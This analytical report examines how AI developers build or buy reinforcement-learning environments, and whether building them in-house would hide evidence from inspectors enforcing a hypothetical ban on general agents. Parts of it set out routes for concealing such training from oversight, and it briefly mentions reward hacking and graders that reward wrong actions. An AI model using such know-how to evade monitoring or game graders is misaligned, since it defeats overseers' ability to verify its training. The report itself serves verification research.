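# Building reinforcement-learning environments in-house to avoid vendor visibility

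## What environment vendors sell and what they can see

A reinforcement-learning environment is software in which an AI model practises tasks such as fixing a bug in a code repository, filling in a spreadsheet or searching a folder of contracts. An automatic grader scores the result, and the developer's training program adjusts the model according to the score. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors use these environments to turn models that answer questions into agents, which work through many steps toward a goal with little human help. Developers build some environments themselves and buy many others from outside vendors.

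When a developer buys environments from vendors, it leaves evidence outside the company, such as a contract, an invoice, and the few hundred lawyers or programmers who did the work. If governments agreed to limit the kinds of AI that companies may build, an inspector might suspect from this evidence that a developer was training a forbidden system. A developer that made everything itself would leave no such evidence, because it would place no orders.

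Vendors and their customers disclose little about the trade. The most useful public account is an interview study that Barber and Denain published with the research group Epoch AI in January 2026. They spoke with nine people on calls and received written answers from nine more. These 18 people worked at environment start-ups, leading developers and "neolabs", which are newer and smaller developers. Four others only checked the findings. The 18 are anonymous, Barber and Denain do not explain how they chose them, and start-up founders have a reason to overstate demand. The study is therefore good evidence of how the trade works but weaker evidence of its size.

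### The training loop

A task pairs an instruction with a grader, inside an environment. For each task, training goes roughly like this:

1. The training program starts a sandbox, an isolated process or virtual machine holding a fresh copy of the environment, and gives the model the instruction.
2. The model acts until it finishes or runs out of time. One complete attempt is a rollout, and the program runs many rollouts of the same task, each in its own sandbox.
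3. The grader scores every rollout.
4. The program changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the moves in the high-scoring rollouts become more likely.

In a typical coding task, the environment is a code repository with some failing tests, plus the tools to edit files and run programs. The instruction is to fix the code. The model reads files, changes a few lines, runs the program, and perhaps tries something else. The grader is the test suite. The failing tests must now pass, and the ones that passed before must still pass.

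Environments for office work need more background material. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the vendor Mercor, described a legal example in a 2026 talk, Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on a real project and outlined the emails, messages and files around it. Language models helped fill in the documents, and Mercor loaded them into copies of Google's office programs. In one task, the model must compare the maximum liability of two companies under a petroleum statute. The grader is a rubric, a lawyer's list of what an accurate answer contains. In many such environments, another language model applies the rubric to each attempt.

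Step 4 works only if the attempts differ. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares each attempt with the average of its group. If *G* attempts at one task earn scores *r*₁ to *r*_G, attempt *i* gets an "advantage" of

*A*_i = *r*_i − (*r*₁ + … + *r*_G) / *G*

which the usual version also divides by the standard deviation of the scores. The program pushes the weights toward attempts with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one. Say one attempt in sixteen passes. The average is 1/16, so the success gets +15/16 and each failure −1/16. If all sixteen fail, or all sixteen pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

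Buyers want tasks that their model can do, but only rarely. Several people told Barber and Denain that they look for a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. (At a 2% pass rate, 64 rollouts contain at least one success about 73% of the time.) A developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, so it has to keep finding harder tasks as the model improves. Because the right difficulty depends on the model, an outsider who reads a well-specified order can infer something about the buyer's model.

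### The goods and the contracts

Some vendors sell application replicas, hiring programmers overseas to copy the interface of a site such as DoorDash so that an agent can practise ordering food without using the real site. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies for its ChatGPT Agent. Other vendors rebuild Slack, Salesforce or Gmail, and a developer can combine several of these into a simulated office. A single replica may support hundreds of tasks. A developer pays for it once and reuses it for later models, so one with a large collection could stop buying for a while and continue training.

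Coding environments are in the highest demand. They usually hold one task each, because setting up another repository takes little work. People with professional knowledge write the instruction and rubric for expert tasks. Some of these tasks take a person a few hours to complete and others up to a month. Foody told the Sequoia Capital audience that certain leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. He was addressing potential customers, so the figure is probably nearer the top of the range than the middle. Mercor also rents out experts by the hour and leaves the customer to organise them, though Foody described this as a small part of the business.

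A buyer can purchase exclusive rights to a set of environments, which two founders in the Epoch interviews estimated cost four to five times the ordinary price, or buy a set that the vendor sells to several customers. A monitor can learn more from an exclusive order, which follows one customer's specification. A vendor designs an off-the-shelf set before it knows who will want it, so the sale reveals little beyond the fact that the customer trains or tests agents.

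Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 environment start-ups, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Most of the money goes to Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which grew by selling human-written data and now sell environments as well. In July 2026 Mercor bought the environment builder Deeptune (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites an industry count that gives four American firms more than 75% of the training-data market. China has a younger trade. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (硅星人, 2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, covers a market in tasks, environments and graders, firms such as UniPat, and rumours of exclusive buyouts.

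### Why a purchase might reveal a breach

The limit comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*. Aguirre would not allow systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, but would allow systems with only one or two of these, with more care where there are two. Driving software, for example, is autonomous but narrow, and an "oracle" that only answers questions is general but passive. An agent that can do most office jobs has all three properties, and according to Foody, a developer training one must cover the applications and tasks of the whole economy. A company that makes driving software would have little reason to order that range. A single order is weak evidence, because a permitted coding assistant needs environments too, and because autonomy, Aguirre writes, runs along a spectrum. Ordinary companies are also starting to buy environments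 to train agents for their own business, according to Foody (2026) in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, and their orders will make suspicious ones harder to spot. A monitor should worry about breadth, such as one buyer ordering legal, medical, accounting and sales tasks in volume, along with replicas of the software used for them.

### What a vendor learns

A vendor that makes tasks to order must know the client's identity, the field, the number of tasks and the deadline to staff the project. It often knows much more. Customers of Scale AI, for years one of the largest vendors, commonly shared proprietary data and prototype products with it, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025).

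The vendor also sees how difficult tasks are for the client's model. Foody said Mercor's quality check starts with ten rollouts of the model that the project is meant to improve, which staff and software then score and review. Dagher says developers run experiments, find what the model still cannot do, and come back for data to fill the gap. Dagher is arguing for a ban on sales to Chinese developers and has an interest in making the data sound valuable, but the description fits the arithmetic above, in which a task is useful only near the limit of what the model can do. A vendor with two years of one client's orders has something like a dated record of what that client's models could not do.

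A security breach at Mercor gave some idea of what such a firm keeps. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that Mercor confirmed the breach in spring 2026, and that unconfirmed reports said the intruders had reached customers' datasets and information about their secret projects. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes, including source code and database records. Nobody has shown publicly that the intruders obtained client plans.

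Vendors do not see what happens after delivery. A customer can use an environment for reinforcement learning, for testing a finished model, or for producing worked examples that another model learns to imitate. When Barber and Denain asked one founder how customers' use was split between worked examples and reinforcement learning, the founder thought it "would be pretty hard to answer". Another interviewee guessed that requests for training outnumber requests for tests by ten or twenty to one, so any given order is probably for training. But this inference could be wrong, and a developer under investigation could say it bought the tasks to check that its model was *not* a capable agent.

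Each vendor also sees only its own share. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, and a start-up that copies shopping sites cannot know that another firm is writing tax tasks for the same client. Mercor keeps separate, closed-off teams for its most important customers. Contractors know even less. The Verge's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes a Mercor contractor who wrote prompts, model answers and grading criteria without learning whose AI she was training or what the project was for.

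This weakens one of Dagher's enforcement ideas, paying bounties to whistleblowers in an industry with tens of thousands of contractors. Such a contractor could report what she was writing, but the client's name would have to come from the vendor's managers or accounts. Dagher's other idea, requiring vendors to establish who their customers are and what they will train, looks stronger because vendors have only a handful of large customers. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from developers of foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

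Without any such duty, outsiders get little information. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. Nobody has published how much of that is spent on environments, which is the part a monitor would care about.

### Four degrees of in-house building

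Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to build environments themselves, such as avoiding the vendor's markup and keeping their priorities private. However, "in-house" covers several arrangements, which differ in who outside the company still knows anything about the work.

The mildest version is for the developer to recruit its own lawyers and accountants and pay them directly. xAI has advertised for "AI tutors" since it launched, and OpenAI is building its own human-data team, according to Kourabi and Patel. Outsiders lose the vendor's order book, the one place where an inspector could have compared several developers' purchases, but the workers remain a possible source of information. A directly engaged contractor probably knows more than the Mercor contractor did, because she knows who is paying her. The developer also has to advertise for people like her, which outsiders can see.

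If a developer uses only its own staff, nobody outside the company knows the fields, volume or schedule of the work, and evidence has to come from employees or company records. But this limits the range of tasks the developer can produce. An AI company employs plenty of people who can write programming and AI-research tasks, but very few who can write a rubric for a tax return or a discharge summary. A wide range of tasks would reveal that the company is building a general agent, but that range is what in-house staff are least able to supply unless the company hires the professionals, which outsiders can notice.

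A developer's own staff can do more with open-source material. Prime Intellect, for example, runs a public hub of environments that anyone can use. Using them creates no contract or invoice, and the host may have a download record at most. Even Dagher's proposed rule would not cover open-source environments. A monitor could inspect all the public environments to work out what a developer might have used, but could not tell which developers had used which ones.

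The last arrangement is to buy a vendor outright. The closest large example is Meta's deal with Scale AI in June 2025, in which Meta took a 49% non-voting stake that valued Scale at more than $29 billion (Axios, *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake*, 2025). Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new "superintelligence" unit but kept a seat on Scale's board (Nguyen, *How Meta’s $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up*, 2025). The deal was formally well short of a takeover, but in January 2026 Kourabi and Patel described Scale as mostly absorbed by Meta.

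Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to pay it about $200 million that year, but within days of the Meta deal five sources told Reuters that Google would leave. Microsoft was also pulling back, and xAI was looking for a way to leave. The sources said these customers feared that a rival might now learn their research priorities and road maps. OpenAI left too, but its departure is weaker evidence. Its spokesperson told Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, that the wind-down had begun before the deal, that Scale had met only a small fraction of its needs, and that it wanted more specialised expertise than Scale had. Google had also been spreading its work among vendors for more than a year. Even so, the episode is the best evidence available that what a vendor sees is valuable to a rival, because companies that knew exactly what they had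 shown Scale moved very large contracts to keep Meta from seeing more. Most of that work was annotation, in which people write and label examples, rather than building environments. An environment order is, if anything, more revealing, because it specifies the job that the agent is to learn.

After a purchase like this, the buyer makes its new orders internally, and no outside firm handles them. Its competitors' orders stay visible at other vendors, such as Handshake, whose chief executive told Reuters that demand had tripled overnight. The acquisition is easy to notice, and an inspector who had read the vendor's books beforehand would know what the buyer had been ordering up to that day.

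## What developers already build for themselves

Meta kept using outside vendors after it bought nearly half of Scale, itself a large vendor. In November 2025, five months after the deal, a Mercor project on Meta's short videos ended abruptly, and contractors told Forbes that its Slack group had at one time held more than 5,000 people. 周 (2026) recounts the episode in *揭秘Mercor*, a profile from the Chinese technology press, and adds that Mercor disputed the coverage. The project was probably annotation rather than environment building. Meta's work with Mercor ended only with the security breach of spring 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. 茄子 describes the break as a suspension that Meta had not lifted by July.

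The other large developers also both build and buy environments, in different proportions, but evidence about those proportions is patchy. The companies' own job adverts describe the work they want done, but not how many environments it produces. Kourabi and Patel offer the fullest company-by-company comparison, but present much of it as their own belief. Journalists have obtained some internal documents, mostly about contractors.

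### OpenAI

OpenAI's agent researchers build environments themselves. The company's job advert for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* describes a team that makes the "data, environments, graders, training methods, and feedback loops" for its next agents. The team's work includes coding, computer use (operating ordinary software as a person would) and coordination among several agents. The new hire will create environments and help steer OpenAI's largest training runs. In a second advert, OpenAI asks for environments and graders made from the real workflows of developers and heavy users. Those workflows presumably come from OpenAI's own products, in which case the company gets the material for these tasks without ordering anything from a vendor.

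The first advert also lists public tests that OpenAI researchers in this role have built. One is GDPval, a set of more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, such as filing a tax return for an invented person. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI wrote it with professionals who had 14 years' experience on average. Experts also graded the results by choosing between the model's answer and a human's. GDPval is a test rather than a training environment, but it is a well-documented case of OpenAI making a broad set of office tasks, and the company needed people from outside the AI business to write and grade them.

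OpenAI has its own software for managing contractors' work. Its Human Data team builds the systems that collect feedback, label data and evaluate models, according to the company's job advert for a *Software Engineer, Research*. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI processes contractors' data through an internal platform named Feather. They expect that as the Human Data team grows, OpenAI will save the margins it pays to vendors and get more data for the same money.

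For now, many of the workers still come through vendors. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026), a second-hand summary in a trade newsletter, describes a project called Stagecraft. OpenAI and the vendor Handshake pay 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers at least $50 an hour to write realistic simulations of work in hundreds of occupations, from soil science to commercial flying. A freelancer invents a persona, sets out the goals and the documents to produce, and writes the instructions. Handshake reviews each submission twice before OpenAI reviews it a third time. One vendor therefore has records of all those occupations under a single customer, which would give a monitor a very clear sign of the project's breadth.

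Handshake also helps OpenAI collect real work. Contractors describe tasks from their present or former jobs and upload the files they produced, including spreadsheets, presentations and code repositories. WIRED uncovered the project, and eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* summarises it. OpenAI wants the files as a human baseline for testing its models. An AI company's own employees would have few such files from most professions.

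The largest number comes from an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). According to the document, OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, but the work described in the article is mostly reading ChatGPT conversations and rating the answers, not building environments. Two of the three contractors Cox spoke to worked for Mercor. The document does show that OpenAI still relied on vendors for people in September 2026, even though it had its own human-data team and platform.

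OpenAI also got its hundreds of website replicas from outside the company. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI uses fewer vendors than Anthropic but spends more on data overall, because it is training models for several purposes at once.

### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic wants some engineers to both build environments and supervise vendors. Its advert *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Virtual Collaborator* is for an engineer to design environments for office work, much of which Anthropic says requires training on "real organizational data and workflows". Another Anthropic advert, reposted on a jobs site, is for an engineer to improve graders, catch reward hacking, make sandboxes reliable at training scale, and manage technical relationships with outside data vendors. Part of Anthropic's in-house work is therefore checking the quality of what it has bought. A monitor who counted its environment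 engineers would learn little about how well the company could manage without suppliers.

Kourabi and Patel call Anthropic an aggressive buyer. It is often a start-up's first customer, and it sometimes gives the start-up advice on building environments. They believe that it requires vendors to use particular sandbox frameworks in most fields, and that it has built a platform for dealing with all its vendors. They think it does this because it wants many interchangeable suppliers, so that prices fall.

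Standard sandboxes would also make it easier for Anthropic to switch from bought tasks to in-house ones, because both could run on the same system. Anthropic would still have to find people to write the tasks. The platform could also help a monitor, because it presumably brings many vendors' work together, and access to it might show the whole range of what Anthropic buys.

The best-known figure for Anthropic's spending on environments comes from a September 2025 report, cited by Barber and Denain, that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Anthropic may not have spent that much, and the sum may include in-house work. The figure shows how much Anthropic cared about environments but gives little indication of where it meant to get them.

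xAI seems to have relied more on direct hiring, and Kourabi and Patel say it is now recruiting more of its AI tutors. Yet it was also a customer of Scale at the time of the Meta deal. Having its own tutors from the beginning had not led it to do without a vendor.

### Developers that own the software or its users

Google does not need to copy the main office programs, because it owns Docs, Sheets, Slides, Drive and Gmail. Its competitors have to train on imitations, and one lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many of these are buggy and useless. Google's product managers also know how hundreds of millions of people use its programs, which should help in choosing realistic tasks. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel wrote that Google had yet to exploit this advantage, and they thought that internal politics was a bigger obstacle than technology. Google has also limited how fast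 outsiders can scrape products such as Gmail, which makes them harder to imitate.

Google still buys from outside vendors. Kourabi and Patel say that researchers in separate teams choose what to buy, mostly for coding and computer use, with a particular interest in machine-learning tasks. Google DeepMind is among Mercor's top customers, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Owning Sheets gives Google an environment but no tasks. Someone who knows accounting still has to write an instruction that an accountant might receive, and a grader that can tell a sound answer from one that is merely plausible. Because the teams buy separately, a monitor might have to add up many small orders before noticing that Google was covering a wide range of work.

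Companies that do not own the software can work with those that do. Barber and Denain point to Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and to OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify and Stripe for shopping. They do not know the terms, but think the software company often helps to create the environments or tasks. Such partnerships fall between buying from a vendor and building alone, so a monitor who looked only at vendors' books would miss them, though the partner would still know what it had helped to make. Some software owners are unwilling to cooperate. Amazon, for example, has sued Perplexity over a shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site.

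Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, can turn data from programmers' daily use of its product into training tasks, according to Barber and Denain. A request typed into the editor is already an instruction about a real repository. Kourabi and Patel say this kind of user data let Cursor and Windsurf, another coding product, train competitive models without the resources of a large lab.

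A monitor should take this route seriously, since it needs no vendor and the supply of tasks grows with the product. However, the tasks are limited to what users do. Cursor's users program, so their activity would not produce tasks in law or nursing. A developer with a general chatbot can draw on a wider range of tasks, and the second OpenAI advert suggests that OpenAI already does. But users' requests don't come with a grader. A repository's tests may be enough to grade the answer to a coding request, but for a request for legal advice, someone has to decide what a good answer contains.

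### Tasks from public code

DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, according to Kourabi and Patel. Foody says some leading developers might buy about twice that many tasks, 50,000, from Mercor each month. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because DeepSeek's tasks came from existing code, while professionals write many of Mercor's individually. Still, DeepSeek's count is good evidence that a developer can produce tens of thousands of coding tasks itself. Kourabi and Patel expect the leading American labs to use similar automated methods, and suggest that a lab with private repositories could go further.

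This does not extend to other kinds of work. GitHub holds millions of programs, often with the tests needed to grade a repair, but no public archive of that size holds law firms' files along with a partner's judgement of each memo. 周 similarly points out that in banking, an agent would have to learn how the analyst searched the documents, dealt with odd figures and revised the model, and a published merger agreement does not show those steps.

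A count of self-made tasks also doesn't show whether the developer bought others. Kourabi and Patel think that the American vendor Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments helped Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 a great deal, but they cite no documents. If they are right, a model's technical report could describe in-house methods accurately and still leave out an important part of the training material. According to 周, Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models, is an important Mercor customer, though nothing public shows what it buys or whether any of it went into Nemotron. A monitor who wanted to know how much a developer had built alone would need its purchase records as well as its technical reports.

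### Why developers build, and why they still buy

One start-up founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. Barber and Denain cite the labs' own expertise in some fields as a motive, along with cost and secrecy.

According to 茄子, Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, and its gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. A developer that hired the same contractors at the same pay could save at most a third of what it pays Mercor, and it would have to spend some of that on its own recruiters and reviewers. Mercor expects its margin to reach 46% next year and 56% by 2030, which it attributes partly to a change in its mix of business. If it tries to charge AI developers more, they will have a stronger reason to build environments themselves.

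Mercor, itself a vendor, says on an undated page that in-house data work "increasingly makes sense", partly for security, and that many vendors have already leaked data. The page is probably old, because it mentions 300,000 experts and the company now claims five million. Mercor makes these points as part of a sales pitch, in which it proposes that customers keep their data on their own platforms while it finds and vets the experts, replaces those who do badly, and charges a flat percentage of their pay.

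A developer with this arrangement could truthfully say that it ran its own data operation, and Mercor might never see a finished task. But Mercor would know that the customer had asked for, say, 200 tax accountants, 150 nurses and 90 insurance adjusters, and how many hours each group had worked. The purchase signal would no longer include details such as the difficulty of the tasks and the weaknesses of the model, but it would still include the range of professions, which is the part a monitor most needs.

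Developers keep the work that depends most on their own researchers' expertise. A lab's researchers know better than any vendor how to set a task in AI research and what their model is supposed to learn next. In the usual division of labour 周 describes, training goals, key tests and data standards generally need close involvement from the developer's researchers, while vendors can find experts, check their qualifications, produce the tasks and run the projects. Stagecraft, where Handshake organises the freelancers and OpenAI makes the last check, fits this description well.

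Developers keep buying from vendors because vendors can staff a project quickly. One founder told Barber and Denain, "They have the guys". According to 周, a developer can ask a vendor for several thousand extra people at short notice and end the project when its needs change. To do that alone, it would have to keep recruiters and managers on its payroll between projects and constantly hire and dismiss contractors. The Mercor page lists these burdens, and although Mercor is a vendor with an interest in emphasizing them, they are real. They are greatest for a developer that wants tax tasks this month and chemistry tasks the next, because one that made only coding tasks could keep a steady team.

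### Vendor sales have kept rising

Mercor's sales to developers have risen steeply, which suggests that in-house teams are not replacing vendors. The Information saw documents showing that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. Roughly $560 million of it came from makers of foundation models. These customers included newer developers, such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, as well as the largest ones.

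Foody said that Mercor's annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) passed $2 billion in June. Mercor told investors to expect $2.8 billion by the end of the year, according to 茄子, and the research firm Sacra estimates it had reached $3 billion by the end of October. These figures include the contractors' pay. On November 10 Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of a year earlier (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). It is also planning an office in Asia, partly to win Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

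Some of this growth is business that moved from one vendor to another. Scale had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, by Kourabi and Patel's account, and then lost most of its work for the big labs. Mercor's revenue rate in October was about twice that, so Scale's lost customers cannot explain all of the growth, although Mercor may have taken work from other firms too. Not all of Mercor's revenue comes from environments. It also sells expert labour and model testing, and it does not publish a breakdown. But it is clearly moving toward environments. It bought Deeptune, which had spent the previous two years recreating hundreds of business applications, and Riley reports that part of the new money will pay for more.

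Mercor forecasts that AI developers will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with large ordinary companies becoming its main customers. It also forecasts total revenue of nearly $69 billion that year, according to 周, and a little under a third of that would be more than $20 billion. The smaller share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Mercor expects the labs to bring the work in-house. Figures in a fundraising document deserve little trust, and at most these show that Mercor is not telling investors to expect the labs to leave.

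As far as the public evidence goes, all the large labs build environments in-house. That does not mean any of them could stop buying when it chose, so it is not enough reason to doubt the purchase signal. DeepSeek has shown that a developer can make its own coding tasks in large numbers. Google has the software, and xAI has long experience of employing tutors directly. None of them is known to have trained an agent for a wide range of office jobs without buying anything, and Google and xAI have both been vendors' customers.

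The rising sales show only that developers choose to buy from vendors while buying is allowed and quick, not that they need to. A lab that orders a thousand legal tasks now gives up some money and some secrecy. Under an agreement that banned general agents, the same order could expose a violation, and a lab that feared exposure would accept far more expense and delay to avoid placing it.

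## How an internal team turns software into training environments

A developer that wants to stop buying environments and still train general agents would have to build three main kinds itself: code repositories with tests, working copies of websites and office programs, and sets of tools with a database behind them. Raw material is plentiful for all three. The effort goes into making each environment start in exactly the same state every time and give a high score only for doing the job. A developer can automate nearly all of that work for code, but people still have a lot to check in a copy of an office program.

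### Coding tasks from repositories

Programmers on GitHub unintentionally produce most of the parts of a coding task. One person reports a fault in an "issue", which can serve as the instruction. Another submits a change that fixes it, often with new tests that can serve as the grader.

Badertdinov and colleagues automated the conversion in *SWE-rebench* (2025). They started from about 450,000 code changes with linked issues and put them through three stages:

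1. Simple rules throw out changes that cannot make a task, such as those without tests.
2. A language model reads the project's files and writes the commands that install it. If the installation fails, the model reads the error message and tries again.
3. The pipeline runs the tests on the old code and again on the fixed code. It keeps the task only if at least one test fails before the fix and passes after it, and every test that passed before still passes.

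The process produced 21,336 valid tasks from about 3,500 repositories, keeping just under 5% of the code changes it started with. A vendor paying lawyers by the hour could not afford to reject so many, but here each rejected change uses little more than computer time. At the same rate, 100,000 tasks would take about 2.1 million code changes.

The third stage shows that the original programmer's fix passes the tests, but not that a different, equally good fix would. If the issue requires an error message for negative numbers, and the test passes only with particular wording, a model can solve the problem and still score zero. Finding and repairing such tests is a separate job.

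In *SWE-smith* (2025), Yang and colleagues instead planted bugs in working code. After installing a repository, they had a language model rewrite one of its functions incorrectly, or a small program make a mechanical edit such as reversing a condition. If an existing test then failed, they kept the bug and had a model write an issue describing the symptoms. They got about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories this way, or about 390 per repository, compared with an average of about six in SWE-rebench. This saved work because they had to do the fiddly step, installation, only 128 times.

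Planted bugs could be poor practice for an agent, since people make other kinds of mistakes. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this incidentally. An agent wrote itself advice from its attempts at different sets of tasks, with its weights unchanged, and was then measured on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues. It solved 47.7% of them without advice. With advice from 300 tasks, it solved 52.1% if the tasks were real and 50.4% if they came from SWE-smith. In the paper's main comparison, the order reversed (49.9% for real tasks and 50.1% for SWE-smith), and repeated runs varied by about two points. Planted bugs look about as useful as real ones here, though advice for a fixed model is a weaker test than training.

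A monitor who saw a developer stop buying coding tasks should therefore conclude very little.

### Application replicas

The interface is the most visible of a replica's four parts. To copy a program for employees' expense claims, for example, the builders click through the product and reproduce its screens and forms, because they rarely have the original source code. They also have to reproduce the rules behind the screens, such as who may approve a claim and what happens to one without a receipt.

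The team then has to fill the copy with invented employees and months of past claims. The records must be consistent, so that a payment in the accounts matches a claim elsewhere. Too little data makes the tasks too easy. If the program holds only three claims, an agent can find the one for a hotel in Lisbon without learning to search.

The copy also has to reset, because every rollout changes the records. The team needs a version it can start dozens of times, each time with a separate database.

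Last, the team writes the graders. For the task "approve the Lisbon claim", the grader can read the database after the agent finishes and check that the claim's status has changed. It must also check that nothing else has changed. Otherwise an agent that approves every claim in the list gets full marks, and training will teach it to do so.

The lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many replicas were buggy and useless, which is what happens when builders hurry. They may copy only the screens and the one route through them that a demonstration would follow. A model making 64 attempts will try other routes, using the search filter, the export button and the back arrow, and some of those do nothing in a hasty copy.

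Such faults actively harm training because the algorithm scores each attempt relative to the others. Suppose four of sixteen attempts complete the task properly, but one of the four uses a filter that corrupts the record, so the grader gives it zero. The average score is 3/16, and that attempt gets an advantage of −3/16 instead of +12/16, which trains the model away from something it did right. The opposite fault, such as a copy that accepts an impossible date, is just as bad because it teaches the model habits that fail in the real product.

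A team finds these faults by having people and models use the copy and the original side by side, which probably accounts for much of the cost of a good replica. A developer's own coding models can presumably write most of the screens by now. Some systems also copy whole websites automatically, but there is little evidence about how good the copies are. Huang and colleagues tested VeriEnv, a system that recreates websites for training, on a set of web tasks. Their agent solved 39.6% of the tasks with advice gathered on the recreated sites, 38.5% with advice from the original test sites and 38.7% with no advice. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the results show at most that neither set of sites taught the agent much.

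### Tool environments written by a model

Many agents act only by calling tools, without using a screen. A tool is a function, such as one that cancels an order given its number. An environment for these agents is a database with functions that read and change it. Since this is all text and code, a language model can write the whole environment.

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) starts from public collections of instructions for tool-using models. A language model works out what software each instruction would need, and the pipeline removes near-duplicates. For each remaining piece of software, the model plans the records, rules and tools, then writes them as a Python program. The pipeline then tests each program for 100 rounds. One model calls the tools, sometimes with deliberate errors such as trying to delete a file that does not exist. A second model reads the code and the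 result to check whether the program behaved correctly. The pipeline discards environments that pass fewer than 85% of the rounds.

The team ended up with 191 environments, averaging about 19 tools each. A model first generates the starting data and then writes a task that can be completed with that data, since an agent can't cancel an order that doesn't exist. The model also writes a list of checks on the final state of the database, and the score is the share of checks that pass. There are about 7,000 "scenarios", each made up of starting data, a task and its checks.

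Using the language models cost $1.02 per environment and about $0.06 per scenario. The 100 rounds of testing accounted for three quarters of the cost per environment. At those rates, the whole collection would cost roughly $640, which one of OpenAI's Stagecraft freelancers earns in at most 13 hours.

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a pipeline that starts from even less, the names of 100 popular websites. A model expands these into 1,000 descriptions of online services and invents ten tasks for each. It then designs the database, because the tasks determine which records the service must hold, and writes the sample data, tools and checks. When code crashes, the pipeline returns the error message to the model, up to five times. A hundred environments cost about $57, and each has an average of 35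 tools and 2,000 lines of code.

Code that runs can still be wrong. When two language models inspected 100 of these environments, one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. Most of the bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs, but they made 12–14% of the tasks impossible. By the same test, bugs blocked about half of EnvScaler's tasks, though Wang and colleagues were judging a competitor. When they had a different model write the environments, its code ran 99% of the time instead of 87%, but 89% of its environments had bugs. These models are now old, and a leading lab's current model should do better.

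Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that trains a 560-billion-parameter model called LongCat, runs the biggest of these projects. According to its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), engineers start with a domain and generate more than 60 tools for it, along with the database and code. Unit tests and a debugging agent catch errors, and over 95% of the designs become working tools. The pipeline then builds a graph of how the tools depend on each other. For instance, an agent cannot change a booking until a search has returned the booking's number.

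To build one environment, the pipeline picks a chain of tools from the graph, fills the database so that the chain works, and has a model write a task that the chain solves. It then adds more tools, so that the agent must choose among at least 20 tools. It adds a tool only when everything that tool depends on is already in place, because missing records could make a correct solution fail. Meituan trained LongCat on more than 10,000 of these environments, in over 20 domains.

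Meituan's engineers also gradually added vague instructions and tool failures to some of the environments, because agents encounter both in real use. On a deliberately unreliable version of τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, the model scored 67.1 after this training and 62.2 without it.

A second Meituan group stayed closer to existing software. For *ToolVerse*, Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) collected descriptions of real tools, some public and some proprietary, and had a model write working versions. They kept only toolsets that passed their unit tests and tasks that another model could solve at least once in eight tries. This gave them 422 environments with about 4,400 tools. The tools resemble real ones, but the data behind them are invented.

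These pipelines let a developer build environments in a wide range of fields for a few hundred dollars without a vendor, which makes purchases a weaker signal where a monitor most relies on them.

### Why a one-dollar environment is not a replica

A website replica costs something like $20,000, and most of the price difference between it and a tool environment reflects what the agent can practise. In a replica, the agent has to find the right menu, notice that a window has covered the form, and type the date in the correct box. In a tool environment, the same job is one function call with labelled fields. Wang and colleagues left out all tasks that needed clicking or moving between pages, and assumed that somebody had already logged in. EnvScaler handles only text and does not simulate slow responses, network faults or the errors typical of real systems.

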